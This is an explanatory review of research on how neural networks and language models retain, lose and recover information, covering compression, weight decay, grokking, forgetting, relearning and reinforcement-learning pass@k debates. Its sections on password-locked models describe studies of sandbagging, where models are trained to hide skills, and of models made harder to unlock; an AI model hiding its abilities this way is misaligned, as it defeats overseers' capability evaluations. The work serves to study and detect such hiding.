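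The study mainly examined OLMo2 7B, a 7-billion-weight model whose developers released copies from many stages of training. The model's information about both input and output rose early in training. Once the training loss began to level off, information about the input slowly fell. Information about the output held steady with single-token labels, as in the 2017 account of fitting and compression, but also fell with labels of three or four tokens.

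Conklin and colleagues found the same two phases in the 32-billion-weight version. The 1-billion version completed the first phase but then fluctuated and drifted away from what they regard as optimal compression. They suggest that a model needs a certain size to compress a given amount of data. Size alone cannot explain this, because in Pythia, another family of models, the 1.4-billion version compressed while the 6.9-billion version was still gaining information late in training. They attribute this to Pythia's training set, which is about 7% as large as OLMo2's.

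They also compared 47 finished models on six benchmarks. Models that kept less information about the current token tended to score higher (a rank correlation of −0.38). The ratio I(T;Y)/I(X;T), which they call optimality, predicted scores better, with a correlation of 0.52. The best predictor, at 0.76, was how much information the states carry about which of two answers human raters preferred. Optimality predicted scores in mathematics, reasoning and factual knowledge, but its correlation with scores on a test of following precise instructions was only 0.07. These correlations don't show that compression improves a model, because the 47 models also differ in size, training data and later fine-tuning.

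The word "optimal" is also open to question. Conklin and colleagues could not compute the true information bottleneck bound for large vocabularies, so they used the line I(X;T) = I(T;Y), which they acknowledge is generally looser. Even this line is not a strict limit when labels are short, because a state may predict the next token from a word ten positions back that is not part of X, and I(T;Y) can then exceed I(X;T). Optimality is also a ratio, so a model whose states held almost no information of either kind could score close to 1.

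### How both results can be true

Injectivity requires only that different prompts produce different states, however small the difference. Conklin and colleagues' estimate depends on how much the states for different tokens or short phrases differ in direction, at the resolution of 100 random directions. It descends from the binned estimates of 2017, and like them it can fall when states move closer together without becoming identical. In exact arithmetic, the true mutual information between the prompt and the last-token state never changes, just as in the 2017 tanh network.

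Scaling every state to length 1 fixes a problem with the older method, whose estimates could change just because all the activations grew. But it creates a new problem when all the states shift by the same amount. The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) are 90° apart. Adding 10 to every number gives (11, 10) and (10, 11), which are only about 5° apart. The measure would register a large loss of information, even though subtracting 10 recovers the original states. If training caused a shift like this, it would look like compression.

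The labels also cover at most a state's own token and the three before it, so a drop in I(X;T) does not mean that the model has lost the start of the prompt. It may mean that wider context or a prediction of what comes next has more influence on the state's direction. A stronger signal can mask a weaker one without erasing it, as the relevant input did to the irrelevant one in the linear student. Conklin and colleagues found that a larger share of the information in the bigger OLMo2 models concerned preceding tokens, and that models with more of this contextual information tended to do better on benchmarks.

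There is a little evidence on whether whole prompts draw closer together as a model trains. When von Strauss trained a small GPT-2 from scratch, the distance between the hardest-to-separate prompts stayed at about a fifth of the average length of a state, with no steady trend. This result comes from only one small model, and it need not conflict with the OLMo2 result, because von Strauss compared whole prompts in the last layer while Conklin and colleagues compared tokens and short phrases across all layers.

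Both papers' titles are therefore somewhat too strong. "Invertible" is accurate in practice for short prompts when the states at every position are available, but nobody has shown it for a single state. "Forgetting" suggests that the information is gone, but the measurements show only that it takes up less of the large-scale arrangement of the states. Nikolaou and colleagues write that if a probe fails, "it is not because the information is missing". That is right in exact arithmetic, but it is little help when a decoder recovers 5% of the text.

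### Middle layers and the last layer

Information can also become harder to use as it passes through a model's layers. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, used the activations from each layer of several language models as features for 32 other tasks, such as sorting texts by topic. In nearly every task, some middle layer did better than the last one. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16% depending on the model, and the best layer was often about halfway through. The comparison favors the middle layers, because the best of many was picked after the results were known. This could explain some of the smaller gains but probably not the largest.

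Skean and colleagues, including Shwartz-Ziv, explain this as a balance between keeping information and discarding noise. As evidence, they measured how widely the token states of a single prompt spread out, using the same kind of entropy as Wickstrøm and colleagues. In Pythia, this entropy dipped in the middle layers and rose again in later layers. The dip deepened during training, while the earliest layers soon stopped changing. BERT, which reads text in both directions, showed little of this pattern.

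By the data-processing inequality, later layers cannot recover information about the prompt that earlier layers have lost, so the dip cannot be a temporary loss of that information. A better description is that the middle layers arrange the information in a way that suits many tasks, and the last layers rearrange it to predict the next token. A simple classifier can then extract more usable information from the middle layers than from the last ones, although the last layers may still hold enough information to identify every prompt.

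Skean and colleagues attribute the pattern to the training objective. Of five image transformers, four were not trained to predict the next patch of an image, and their features improved with each layer up to the last. The fifth, AIM, was trained to do so, and its best features came from the middle layers, where its entropy also dipped. One such image model is weak evidence, but Mamba, a language model that predicts the next token without attention, also did better on the 32 tasks with its middle layers than with its last.

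## Does knowledge disappear from the weights when training stops using it?

What a model learns in training stays in its weights until something changes them. If a language model has learned the capital of Peru and its later training never involves Peru, the loss is the same with or without the fact, so the gradient doesn't push towards deleting it.

Any erasure must have another cause. Weight decay can shrink the weights involved, or new learning can overwrite them as a side effect. A model may also be so full that it can learn new things only by losing old ones.

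*Learning reveals invisible structure in low-rank RNNs* (2026) describes a direct test of what happens to weights that do not affect the loss. Recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, started with identical weights and learned either task A or task B. All of them then learned task C. The researchers calculated two sets of quantities from the final weights, one that affected the loss and one that did not, and added a little noise to both. A simple classifier could still tell which task a network had learned first from the quantities that did not affect the loss, but did no better than chance with the quantities that did.

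### The half-life of an unused weight

Weight decay multiplies every weight by slightly less than 1 at each training step. In AdamW, a version of the Adam optimiser that is common in language-model training, a weight with no gradient changes by

w_new = (1 − ηλ) w_old

where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. The weight halves after about ln 2/(ηλ) steps, where ln 2 ≈ 0.693. With η = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, which are ordinary settings for pretraining a large model, the half-life is about 23,000 steps. Fine-tuning typically uses a much lower learning rate. At η = 0.00001 the half-life is about 690,000 steps, so a fine-tuning run of 1,000 steps removes about 0.1% of an unused weight.

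Pretraining lasts long enough for weight decay to matter. Over 500,000 steps with an average learning rate of 0.00015, an unused weight would shrink to about 0.06% of its original size. Decay could therefore remove something that a model learned early in pretraining and never needed again. A short fine-tuning run leaves almost all of an unused weight in place, and many fine-tuning runs set λ to zero, which turns decay off.

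The calculation assumes that the weight has exactly zero gradient, which is rarely true in a real network because many features share each weight. Even a faint gradient can matter more than decay. Adam divides each gradient by its typical recent size, so a weak gradient that keeps the same sign can move a weight by about η per step. Decay with λ = 0.1 moves a weight of 0.02 by 0.002η per step, which is 500 times less.

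Low numerical precision can also prevent weight decay. In the bfloat16 format, adjacent numbers differ by roughly 0.4% or more, so subtracting a millionth of a weight and rounding the result gives back the same weight. Decay at the fine-tuning rate works only if the training program keeps a more precise copy of the weights, as many do.

Knowledge does not shrink in proportion to the weights. If a fact depends on two unused weights in a row, its effect on the output is proportional to their product, so it halves twice as fast as either weight. But halving all the scores a model gives to possible answers does not change which answer comes first. A weak signal may still be recoverable, like the B in A + 0.01B, until noise or rounding hides it.

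### Grokking and the removal of memorised answers

The clearest case of real removal comes from small networks that learn arithmetic. They first memorise their training examples and do badly on new ones. Much later in training, they begin to answer nearly all new examples correctly, a delayed change that researchers call grokking.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The final network used a general method that works like a clock face. It turned each number into angles at five different rates of rotation, or frequencies, added the two numbers' angles at each frequency, and used the sums to find the answer.

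Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies the general method used, so they could remove those frequencies from the network's outputs and measure how well it still did on the training examples. For the first 1,400 steps the network mostly memorised, and removing the frequencies barely reduced its performance. Between steps 1,400 and 9,400 removing them reduced performance more and more, because the network was gradually shifting from memorised answers to the general method, although its ordinary training and test losses barely moved. From step 9,400 to step 14,000 the total size of the weights fell sharply and the test loss dropped. Nanda and colleagues call this last phase cleanup, and attribute it to weight decay removing the memorised solution.

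The timing of the cleanup fits the half-life formula. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, the half-life is about 690 steps, so a weight with no gradient would shrink to about 1% of its size over the 4,600 steps of cleanup. The same shrinkage would take about 153,000 steps at the pretraining settings above and 4.6 million at the fine-tuning settings.

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) explains why a network stops relying on memorised answers even though they are correct. Training with weight decay minimises the ordinary loss plus a penalty proportional to the sum of squared weights. A circuit is a part of the network that carries out a particular calculation. Once the network has both a memorising circuit and a general one, it can reduce the penalty while staying equally confident in its answers by strengthening whichever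 circuit needs smaller weights. The memorising circuit needs larger weights as the number of training examples grows, but the general circuit does not. Above some critical number of examples, the general circuit therefore incurs the smaller penalty.

This theory predicted that a network could also switch back from the general method to memorising. Varma and colleagues took networks that had learned the general method and continued training them on a small subset of the same examples. When the subset was small enough, memorising it required smaller weights than the general method did, and accuracy on the rest fell from 100% to nearly zero. This happened even though the general method still gave the correct answer for every training example. Accuracy after this "ungrokking" depended on the size of the subset and hardly at all on the strength of the weight decay.

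*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) reports a similar cleanup in networks trained on other mathematical operations. Weight decay does not explain every case, however. *Omnigrok* (2022) found that weaker decay prolonged memorisation, but that with very weak decay the network generalised sooner than it would if decay alone set the pace, in which case halving the decay would double the time to generalise. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that grokking can occur without any weight decay and suggest that gradient descent itself may have a similar effect. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) reports that too little decay leaves the network memorising and too much makes it collapse.

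Cleanup also may not have removed everything. When Nanda and colleagues deleted every output component except those of the general method, the loss fell by another 70%, so the deleted components had still been interfering slightly. The researchers did not establish whether those components included traces of the memorised answers.

Much of this may not apply to facts in a language model. Cleanup depends on the network having a more efficient way to produce the same answers, and no general rule gives the capital of Peru. Varma and colleagues also note that realistic models contain many circuits with widely varying efficiency and learning speeds, whereas the arithmetic networks had two distinct groups of circuits.

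### Overwriting

New learning can damage old knowledge much faster than decay can. Researchers have called this catastrophic forgetting since the late 1980s. It happens because different facts share weights.

Consider a single layer that stores facts by turning a "key" k, the numbers that represent a question, into h = Wk, from which later layers read the answer. One training step on a new fact b changes W by −ηδ_b k_bᵀ, where δ_b is the gradient of the loss with respect to that fact's h. For an old fact a, this changes h by

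−η (k_b · k_a) δ_b

so the damage depends on the overlap k_b · k_a between the two keys. If each key has length 1 and the overlap is 0.3, the old fact's activations move 30% as far as the new fact's, in the same direction. If the keys are at right angles, the old fact does not change.

*Understanding Memorisation in LLMs* (2024) describes an experiment in which Pythia-1B memorised a series of random character strings, one after another. No general rule can help a model remember such strings. As Pythia-1B learned each new string, its accuracy on the earlier ones fell, but it forgot strings from later in the series more slowly.

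Overwriting also happens during ordinary pretraining. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, traced how Pythia models memorised particular passages. Updates from other text often caused the models to forget passages that occur many times in the training data. The researchers argue that this is why a model needs to see such passages so often before it can recite them.

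### How much the weights can hold

A model with no room left has to forget something to store anything new. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured capacity by training transformers on random data, which has no patterns to learn and can only be memorised. As the dataset grew, the amount memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter (a single weight).

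Other methods give lower figures. Allen-Zhu and Li measured about 2 bits per parameter for invented facts when the model saw each fact 1,000 times, and about 1 bit when it saw each one 100 times, according to *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026). *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits for small transformers trained to memorise random labels. The figure evidently depends on the data and training, so none of these is a fixed property of transformers.

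At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold 16 billion bits, or 2 gigabytes. Learning 10,000 new facts of 50 bits each would take 500,000 bits, about 0.003% of that capacity. Even if the model were full, it would need to lose only about 500,000 bits of old information, provided that training overwrote no more than necessary. Lack of capacity is therefore unlikely to explain why a small fine-tuning run causes widespread forgetting.

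Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, tested whether models forget because they lack room or because new training overwrites old knowledge. They fine-tuned models on new text while penalising any change in the models' predictions on text resembling their old training data, which the models could generate themselves. The penalty almost eliminated forgetting in a model with 205 million parameters as it learned from mathematical text. The model therefore had room for both old and new knowledge, and without the penalty it had forgotten only because nothing in the loss protected the old knowledge.

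The penalty did not work as well for a model that had little spare capacity. Marek and colleagues trained a model of 6 million parameters on 100 billion tokens of English and Spanish, or about 17,000 tokens per parameter. It could then get better at Spanish only by getting worse at English. A counterpart trained on only 20 tokens per parameter improved its Spanish without getting worse at English. Developers now train some small models on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter, so capacity may limit them too.

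### Savings and the never-trained baseline

To find out whether a model has lost a fact or only stopped giving it, researchers often retrain the model and see whether the fact comes back. This test can easily mislead. Suppose a model answered 95% of 200 questions about an invented town correctly, but only 4% after fine-tuning on something else. Researchers then retrain it on the 200 answers, and after 50 steps it scores 90%.

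The retraining supplied the answers, so a model that had never seen the town might have done just as well. A never-trained baseline tests for this by putting a comparable model that never saw the material through the same retraining. The table gives two possible results.

| Model | Score before retraining | Score after 50 steps | Steps to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that forgot the town | 4% | 90% | 50 |
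| Never-trained model, possibility 1 | 4% | 90% | 50 |
| Never-trained model, possibility 2 | 4% | 35% | 200 |

If the baseline matches the first possibility, the recovery is no evidence that anything survived. If it matches the second, the forgetful model learned four times as fast, and something from its earlier training must have helped. The usual measure of this advantage is savings, which Hermann Ebbinghaus introduced in 1885 for human memory:

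savings = 1 − (steps to relearn) / (steps for the never-trained model)

Savings are 0% in the first case and 75% in the second. Researchers can also retrain on 100 of the questions and test on the other 100. If the answers are unrelated, the retraining cannot teach the ones being tested, and a never-trained model will still score at chance. Researchers need the same baselines to judge whether deliberate unlearning has worked.

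Speech recognition models that seem to have lost a whole language still relearn it faster than models that never knew it. Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, trained models on one language and then abruptly switched them to another, to imitate children adopted abroad. In one model that switched from German to French, accuracy at predicting the next piece of a German transcript fell to 25.9%. It scored 25.4% when the researchers scrambled the audio information, so it was making almost no use of the audio. When retrained on German, such models reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than models that had learned only French.

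Most of this advantage came from starting with German in particular. The models that had begun with German also needed 12.8% fewer steps than a second baseline of models that had begun with English, so starting with English had saved less than 2%. When the researchers exchanged groups of layers between models, the advantage shrank most when they exchanged the earliest layers, which process basic features of sound.

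For single facts, the baseline must also rule out familiarity with the names and wording. In *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, Zhou (2026) taught invented facts to Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model. One version of the model learned the correct fact. A second saw the same names and possible answers equally often but never the link between them, and a third learned a wrong answer to the same question. All three then trained on the same stream of other facts before training on the correct fact.

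The version that had learned the correct fact relearned it faster than the version that had seen only the names and answers. Averaged over five points in the first 16 updates, its odds of giving the right answer had grown by about a further 19%. Learning a wrong answer first gave no detectable advantage, so practice with the question does not explain the result. In a rougher comparison with facts the model had never seen, earlier learning reduced the number of updates needed by about 18%.

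The forgetting in Zhou's experiment was only partial, since the version that had learned the fact still gave it a somewhat higher probability when relearning began. Adjusting for this head start did not remove the advantage. Zhou also tried to cause complete forgetting, but this damaged the whole model too badly for a meaningful comparison.

Savings of 14% and 18% are real but modest, since the models in both experiments had to repeat more than four-fifths of the training steps. However, the number of steps doesn't measure how much information survived, because a model could store a fact almost intact and still need many steps to connect it to the right output.

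### Forgotten classes that a probe still finds

Researchers can use probes to look for lost knowledge without retraining the network. *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (2022) compares how well a new linear classifier recognises old classes from a network's activations before and after the network learns another task. The classifier often did almost as well afterwards, even when the network's own answers had become much worse.

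*Heads collapse, features stay* (2025) calls the loss of this information from the activations "deep forgetting" and the loss of correct answers at the output "shallow forgetting". To reduce both, the researchers mixed old examples into the new training data. A small stock of old examples kept the classes separable in the activations, but preserving the network's correct answers took a much larger one.

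These results show that the final layer can fail on the old classes while the activations still separate them. They are weaker evidence that the network retains knowledge of those classes, because a probe can do fairly well even on a network with random weights, as Hermann and Lampinen found. Measuring how much of the probe's success comes from retained knowledge requires a comparison with a network that never trained on the old classes.

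### Forgetting that reverses itself

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, used the design that tests on separate facts. They trained a model on biographies of 100,000 invented people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps of this last stage, its accuracy on the original people dropped from nearly 100% to about 10%.

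At various points, Zheng and colleagues retrained a copy of the model on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. A copy made after the first 150 steps of training on the new people scored nearly 100%, and one made at the end of that training still scored 96%. The retraining could not have taught the copies the details of the people in the test, so those details must have survived in the weights. The researchers call this spurious forgetting. They think the model lost its "task alignment", meaning its ability to apply what it knew to the task.

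In another example from Zheng and colleagues, Llama-2-7B-Chat refused every harmful request in a standard test, but refused none after fine-tuning on ten examples that gave it an obedient persona. Training it on refusals to ten harmful requests brought the refusal rate back to about 99%. Zheng and colleagues see this as a recovery of earlier safety training, but a model without any safety training might also learn to refuse from ten examples.

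Forgotten facts can come back without retraining on old material. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on two groups of invented people. The first group's attributes, such as home town and employer, came from one half of the possible answers, and the second group's came from the other half. They then fine-tuned the model on new people whose attributes came from the second group's half. Accuracy on the first group collapsed before the model had learned the new facts, partly recovered as it learned them, and then slowly declined.

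A fact can disappear from a model's output and come back, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model is asked for the home town of a person it learned about before fine-tuning. The right answer is Boston, and the model gives Boston a score of 8, Denver 5 and Paris 4. Boston and Denver are in the first half of the possible answers, and Paris is in the second. Early fine-tuning raises the scores of answers from the second half, and because all questions about home towns have similar keys, it adds 6 points to Paris for this person too. Paris now beats Boston by 10 to 8, but Boston is still ahead of Denver, and subtracting the 6 points from Paris restores the right answer.

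Palit and colleagues did this subtraction on the real scores, removing the average change across old facts of the same kind. The collapse vanished, leaving only the slow decline. They attribute the recovery during training to normalisation, a step in transformers that rescales activations to a standard size. Because of this rescaling, a large shift common to all facts leaves less room for what is specific to each one. This makes the new people harder to tell apart, so training eventually reverses much of the shift. The slow decline comes from changes specific to each old fact, which keep accumulating. Palit and colleagues count only this decline as real erasure.

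They saw the same collapse, recovery and decline in OLMo 2 1B, a language model trained on ordinary text, when they taught it random facts about invented people. When they taught it the manufacturers of real products instead, the old facts did not recover on their own. In both cases, removing the strongest direction of change from each weight matrix brought back most of the lost facts, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect.

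That edit is weaker evidence than the spontaneous recovery because calculating it requires the original weights, which contained the old facts. But one direction per matrix is unlikely to hold many separate facts, and the edited model recalled more old facts than the unedited model at the same accuracy on new facts.

These recoveries are much larger than the savings in the relearning experiments, but the methods measure different things. Zheng and colleagues had to restore only a general way of answering, which then worked for thousands of facts at once, whereas Zhou had to strengthen one fact at a time. The amount of damage also varied, since Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned at a very low learning rate, and higher rates caused more forgetting in experiments by Marek and colleagues and by Palit and colleagues.

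### Memorised text that resurfaces

Models can also seem to forget a passage from their training data and later recite it. *Memorization Without Overfitting* (2022) reports that when a model trains on a special batch of text and does not train on it again, its memory of the batch declines at first but levels off above zero. Larger models forget less. Some of what remains is probably not memory, because a language model can predict many words of a text it has never seen.

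Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, studied complex passages that Pythia-1B and Amber-7B seemed to have seen only once in training, with unseen text as a control. They gave each model the first 32 tokens of a passage and counted how many token edits would turn the model's continuation into the real next 64 tokens. For some passages, the continuation was more than 50 edits off at one point in training and fewer than 10 off later, although the model had apparently not seen the passage again.

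To test whether the text was already in the weights at the earlier point, Duan and colleagues made 200 copies of the model, added small random numbers to every weight in each copy, and kept the continuation closest to the real text. This recovered many of the passages that the model would later recite, which sampling 200 continuations from the unchanged model did not reliably do. The same procedure did not recover passages that the model never recited or had not yet seen.

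The control makes it unlikely that noise produced these passages by luck, but the model may have seen them more than once. Duan and colleagues excluded passages that shared a run of 30 or more tokens with other training text, which would not catch every reworded copy. Two of their printed examples, a website disclaimer and an automatic message from an Ubuntu chat channel, probably exist in many versions. In the chat example, the model's later continuations drifted towards different wording of the same message, as one would expect if it had since seen other versions.

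Resurfacing was also rare. Duan and colleagues found that the model could not recite the vast majority of the passages at either of the first two points they compared. Under random noise, passages it had seen but never recited behaved much like passages it had not seen.

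## Can a model keep abilities that it no longer shows?

An ability, such as counting the letters in a string, is harder to check than a single fact because it is a procedure that has to work on new inputs. When a model stops showing an ability, we can't tell from its answers whether the procedure is gone or just no longer affects the output. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) investigated this in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, using small models whose procedures they knew or could control.

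### Counting a different letter

Jain and colleagues made small transformers that count the letter a in a string. For some, they wrote a short counting program and converted it directly into transformer weights with a tool called Tracr. They trained the others on strings from an artificial grammar. They then fine-tuned both kinds of model to count b instead.

In some of the fine-tuning data, b always occurred once more than a, so a model could get the right answer by counting a as before and adding 1. Models that had rarely counted b in pretraining seem to have done this, since they did well on new strings only when the pattern held.

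A linear probe could usually still read the number of a's from a fine-tuned model's activations. It did noticeably worse only when the model had rarely counted b's in pretraining and the fine-tuning used the higher of two learning rates (a tenth of the pretraining rate instead of a hundredth). Jain and colleagues also searched for neurons whose removal would restore the old ability. After fine-tuning at the lower rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the model's ability to count a's and made it worse at counting b's. This is stronger evidence than the probe's result, because the model itself produced the old answers, and deleting a few neurons is unlikely to create a counting procedure. Jain and colleagues call the small learned change a "wrapper" around the old ability.

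They also retrained the models to count a. Models that had often counted b in pretraining recovered the ability within 100 to 1,000 steps, and models that had rarely done so took about 3,000. A baseline that had learned to count b but never a needed 4,500 steps, so the other models needed 33% to 98% fewer. This was a demanding baseline because it could already count a different letter.

Jain and colleagues then tested a more realistic case, using language models trained on simple children's stories. They fine-tuned these models to stop writing plot twists and later retrained them to write twists again. Before the retraining, one fine-tuned model put twists in 12% of its stories, the same as a baseline that had never trained on stories with twists. After 30 steps of retraining, the fine-tuned model reached 56% and the baseline 31%, but after 3,000 steps the fine-tuned model was at 75% and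 the baseline at 81%. Nearly all the percentages are multiples of a sixteenth, which suggests that each comes from only about 16 stories. The training loss is better evidence, because in the fine-tuned models it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the baselines never reached.

### Skills behind a password

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, deliberately hid abilities in language models so that they would know exactly which abilities there were to recover. They trained the models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then fine-tuned these "password-locked" models on good answers, without the password, and compared the resulting scores with the models' scores when given the password.

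On programming and mathematics problems, a single worked solution often restored most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, probably because each one taught the model less. The correct letter out of four options carries at most 2 bits of information, whereas a worked solution demonstrates a whole way of answering.

A single solution can't teach a model to program, so the model must already have had most of the skill. Training on one subject or difficulty level also usually restored performance on the others, even in models that had a separate password for each. Training on a subject that the lock had never covered was much less effective.

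Fine-tuning did not always restore the full hidden ability. Locked models trained on reference explanations of mistakes in code never explained mistakes as well as they did with the password. Greenblatt and colleagues think this is because the locked models had learned the skill by imitating another model, which reinforcement learning had made better at explaining mistakes than training on the reference explanations could. Demonstrations from the same source as the hidden skill restored nearly all of it. When trained on mediocre demonstrations from another model, Llama-7B, the locked models did better than Llama-7B but often stayed far below their own best, however many demonstrations they had.

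The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, which needs a way to score answers but no demonstrations. It recovered most of the performance in programming and in explaining mistakes. It did worse in mathematics, where the locked model gave too few correct answers for the training to reward.

### Models that are harder to unlock

Fine-tuning on a few correct examples is still the most widely adopted method for eliciting hidden abilities, according to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026). In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026), Le, Tan and Williams-King tested it on eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. On school science questions, fine-tuning closed 90% to 103% of the gap between the locked and unlocked scores.

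They also closed 94% to 101% of the gap without changing any weights, by setting one component of the activations in each of five layers to the value it usually has when the password is present. This value was the same for every question, so it could not have supplied the answers. This rules out the possibility that the models were relearning the material.

Le and colleagues had much less success with a type of model that Hofstätter and colleagues introduced in *The Elicitation Game* (2025). These models had extra training to make the hidden skill harder to restore. In a reconstruction of this type, neither fine-tuning nor any of the activation edits closed more than 19% of the gap. The model still had the skill, since it did almost as well as the original when given the password. Failing to restore an ability is therefore weak evidence that the ability is gone.

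The measured recovery also depends on the scoring method. Le and colleagues tested the activation edit on the harder model that Hofstätter and colleagues had released. The edit seemed to recover 89% of the gap when they looked only at which answer letter the model rated most likely. When the model had to write freely, much of its text was incoherent, and the genuine recovery was 35%.

### What pass@k measures

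A similar question arises when training makes a model better. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts mathematics or programming problems, an automatic checker marks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Researchers disagree about whether this teaches the model new reasoning or brings out reasoning the base model (the model before this training) could already do.

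Much of the argument is about pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and a model's score is the average over all the problems in a test. The table shows an invented test with two problems.

| Model | Problem 1, per attempt | Problem 2, per attempt | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
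| Base | 10% | 2% | 6% | 42% | 99.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 80% | 0% | 40% | 50% | 50% |

The trained model does far better with a single attempt, but the base model does better with 14 or more. After training, the model solves problem 1 more reliably but no longer solves problem 2.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, reported this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 percentage points more problems than the same model after reinforcement learning, when each had 128 attempts per problem. In a separate experiment, the success rate on the training problems with one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

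A model given many attempts might guess the right answer by luck, so the researchers read the base model's reasoning on 25 school-level problems that it rarely solved. They found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. The trained model also solved almost no contest problems that the base model could not. In a check of only two problems, the base model assigned fairly high probability to the trained model's solutions.

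Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model limits what a model can do after this kind of training. By contrast, a model that learned from a stronger model's written solutions beat its base model at every k they plotted. They acknowledged that pass@k becomes meaningless if k is extremely large, because random text would eventually contain a correct solution, but they regarded up to 1,024 attempts as realistic.

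### Gains hidden by losses

If a model's pass@256 falls, it has lost the ability to solve more problems than it has learned to solve, but it could still have learned some. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tracked individual problems during the training of a mathematics model with 7 billion weights. Early in training, the model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but as training continued it became unable to solve a larger number of others.

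Luck could explain some of the gains. A model with a 0.1% success rate on a problem has a 77% chance of failing all 256 attempts, so sampling the base model again would also turn up some "new" solutions. A second experiment is less open to this objection. During training, the model normally makes eight attempts at each problem. If even one succeeds, the model would almost certainly solve that problem within 256 attempts, so more training on it can hardly raise pass@256 but can make the model's answers less varied. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems the model had failed all eight times, pass@256 rose above the base model's on two difficult tests.

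They turned this idea into a training method that put most of the weight on such problems. The trained model equalled or beat the base model's pass@256 on four tests, but on three of them the difference was less than half a percentage point. On the fourth, a 30-problem contest, pass@256 rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, or three more problems solved.

Small tests also make the original crossovers uncertain. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a fall in pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3% as evidence that reinforcement learning does not expand what a model can do, but on a 30-problem test that fall would be a single problem. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (Yang, 2026) set a stricter standard, requiring the trained model to be reliably ahead at some small k and reliably behind at a larger one.

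Only one of nine public models met this standard when tested with the usual limits on answer length, and it no longer did after a correction for the number of tests. For some of the others, the test was too weak to be conclusive. In one case, it had only a 14% chance of confirming a crossing of the size that Yang estimated.

The limits on answer length also distorted the comparison. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, one base model hit the limit in 31% of its attempts, compared with 12% for its trained version, and the unfinished answers counted as wrong. Yang therefore ran a cleaner test with 1,060 new competition problems and a limit of 32,000 tokens. Two trained models with 1.5 billion weights were 8 and 11 points ahead of their base model on a single attempt but about 2 points behind it at 128 attempts. Two trained models with 7 billion weights were 4 and 5 points ahead on a single attempt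 and never fell measurably behind with more attempts.

The whole deficit at large k came from 2% to 3% of the problems that the base model could solve. On these problems, the trained model settled on a wrong answer and kept repeating it, although hard problems became easier on average. One base model solved each of two contest problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved one 105 times and the other 0 times.

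In another experiment, Yang trained four versions of a 1.5-billion-weight model with reinforcement learning and gave the models up to 4,096 attempts at each of 3,000 problems. All four versions fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts and stayed behind. A version that learned by imitating example answers stayed ahead throughout.

The newest evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than Yue and colleagues made. Reinforcement learning can make a model lose solutions it could previously find, but the losses are small in the cleanest tests and do not appear in every model. These losses also do not show that the model learned nothing new.

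### Hidden, recombined or newly learned

There are at least three possible explanations when a model improves quickly. It may have had the complete ability all along, it may have had the parts and learned to combine them, or it may have learned something new very fast. Pass@k cannot reliably distinguish these. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time. It would solve the problem about once in a million attempts, so its pass@256 would be about 0.02%. If training raises the reliability of each step to 90%, the model solves the problem in 12% of attempts. Measured by pass@256, this looks like a new ability, although the model could already do each step half the time.

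A better test is to give the same short training to the model in question and to two comparison models. One has the separate parts but has never combined them. The other, a never-trained baseline, has neither the parts nor the combination. The researchers then test all three on problems that the training examples do not answer.

| Explanation | Model in question | Model with only the parts | Never-trained baseline |
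|---|---|---|---|
| Complete hidden ability | Fast | Slow | Slow |
| Parts newly combined | Fast | Fast | Slow |
| Fast new learning | Fast | Fast | Fast |

The counting experiment comes close to this design. Its baseline could count b and so had much of what it needed to count a, but it still took longer to learn to count a than the models that had done so before. This suggests that those models had kept more of the ability than counting b provides. The activation edit shows, without a comparison model, that the password-locked models kept their ability, because it restored the answers without any training on them.

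Reinforcement learning also seems to improve factual recall more by bringing out facts a model already has than by teaching it new ones. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that trained models recalled facts much more often than base models when given up to 64 attempts, but that the gap narrowed as the number of attempts approached 256. The base models apparently had many of the same facts but rarely produced them.

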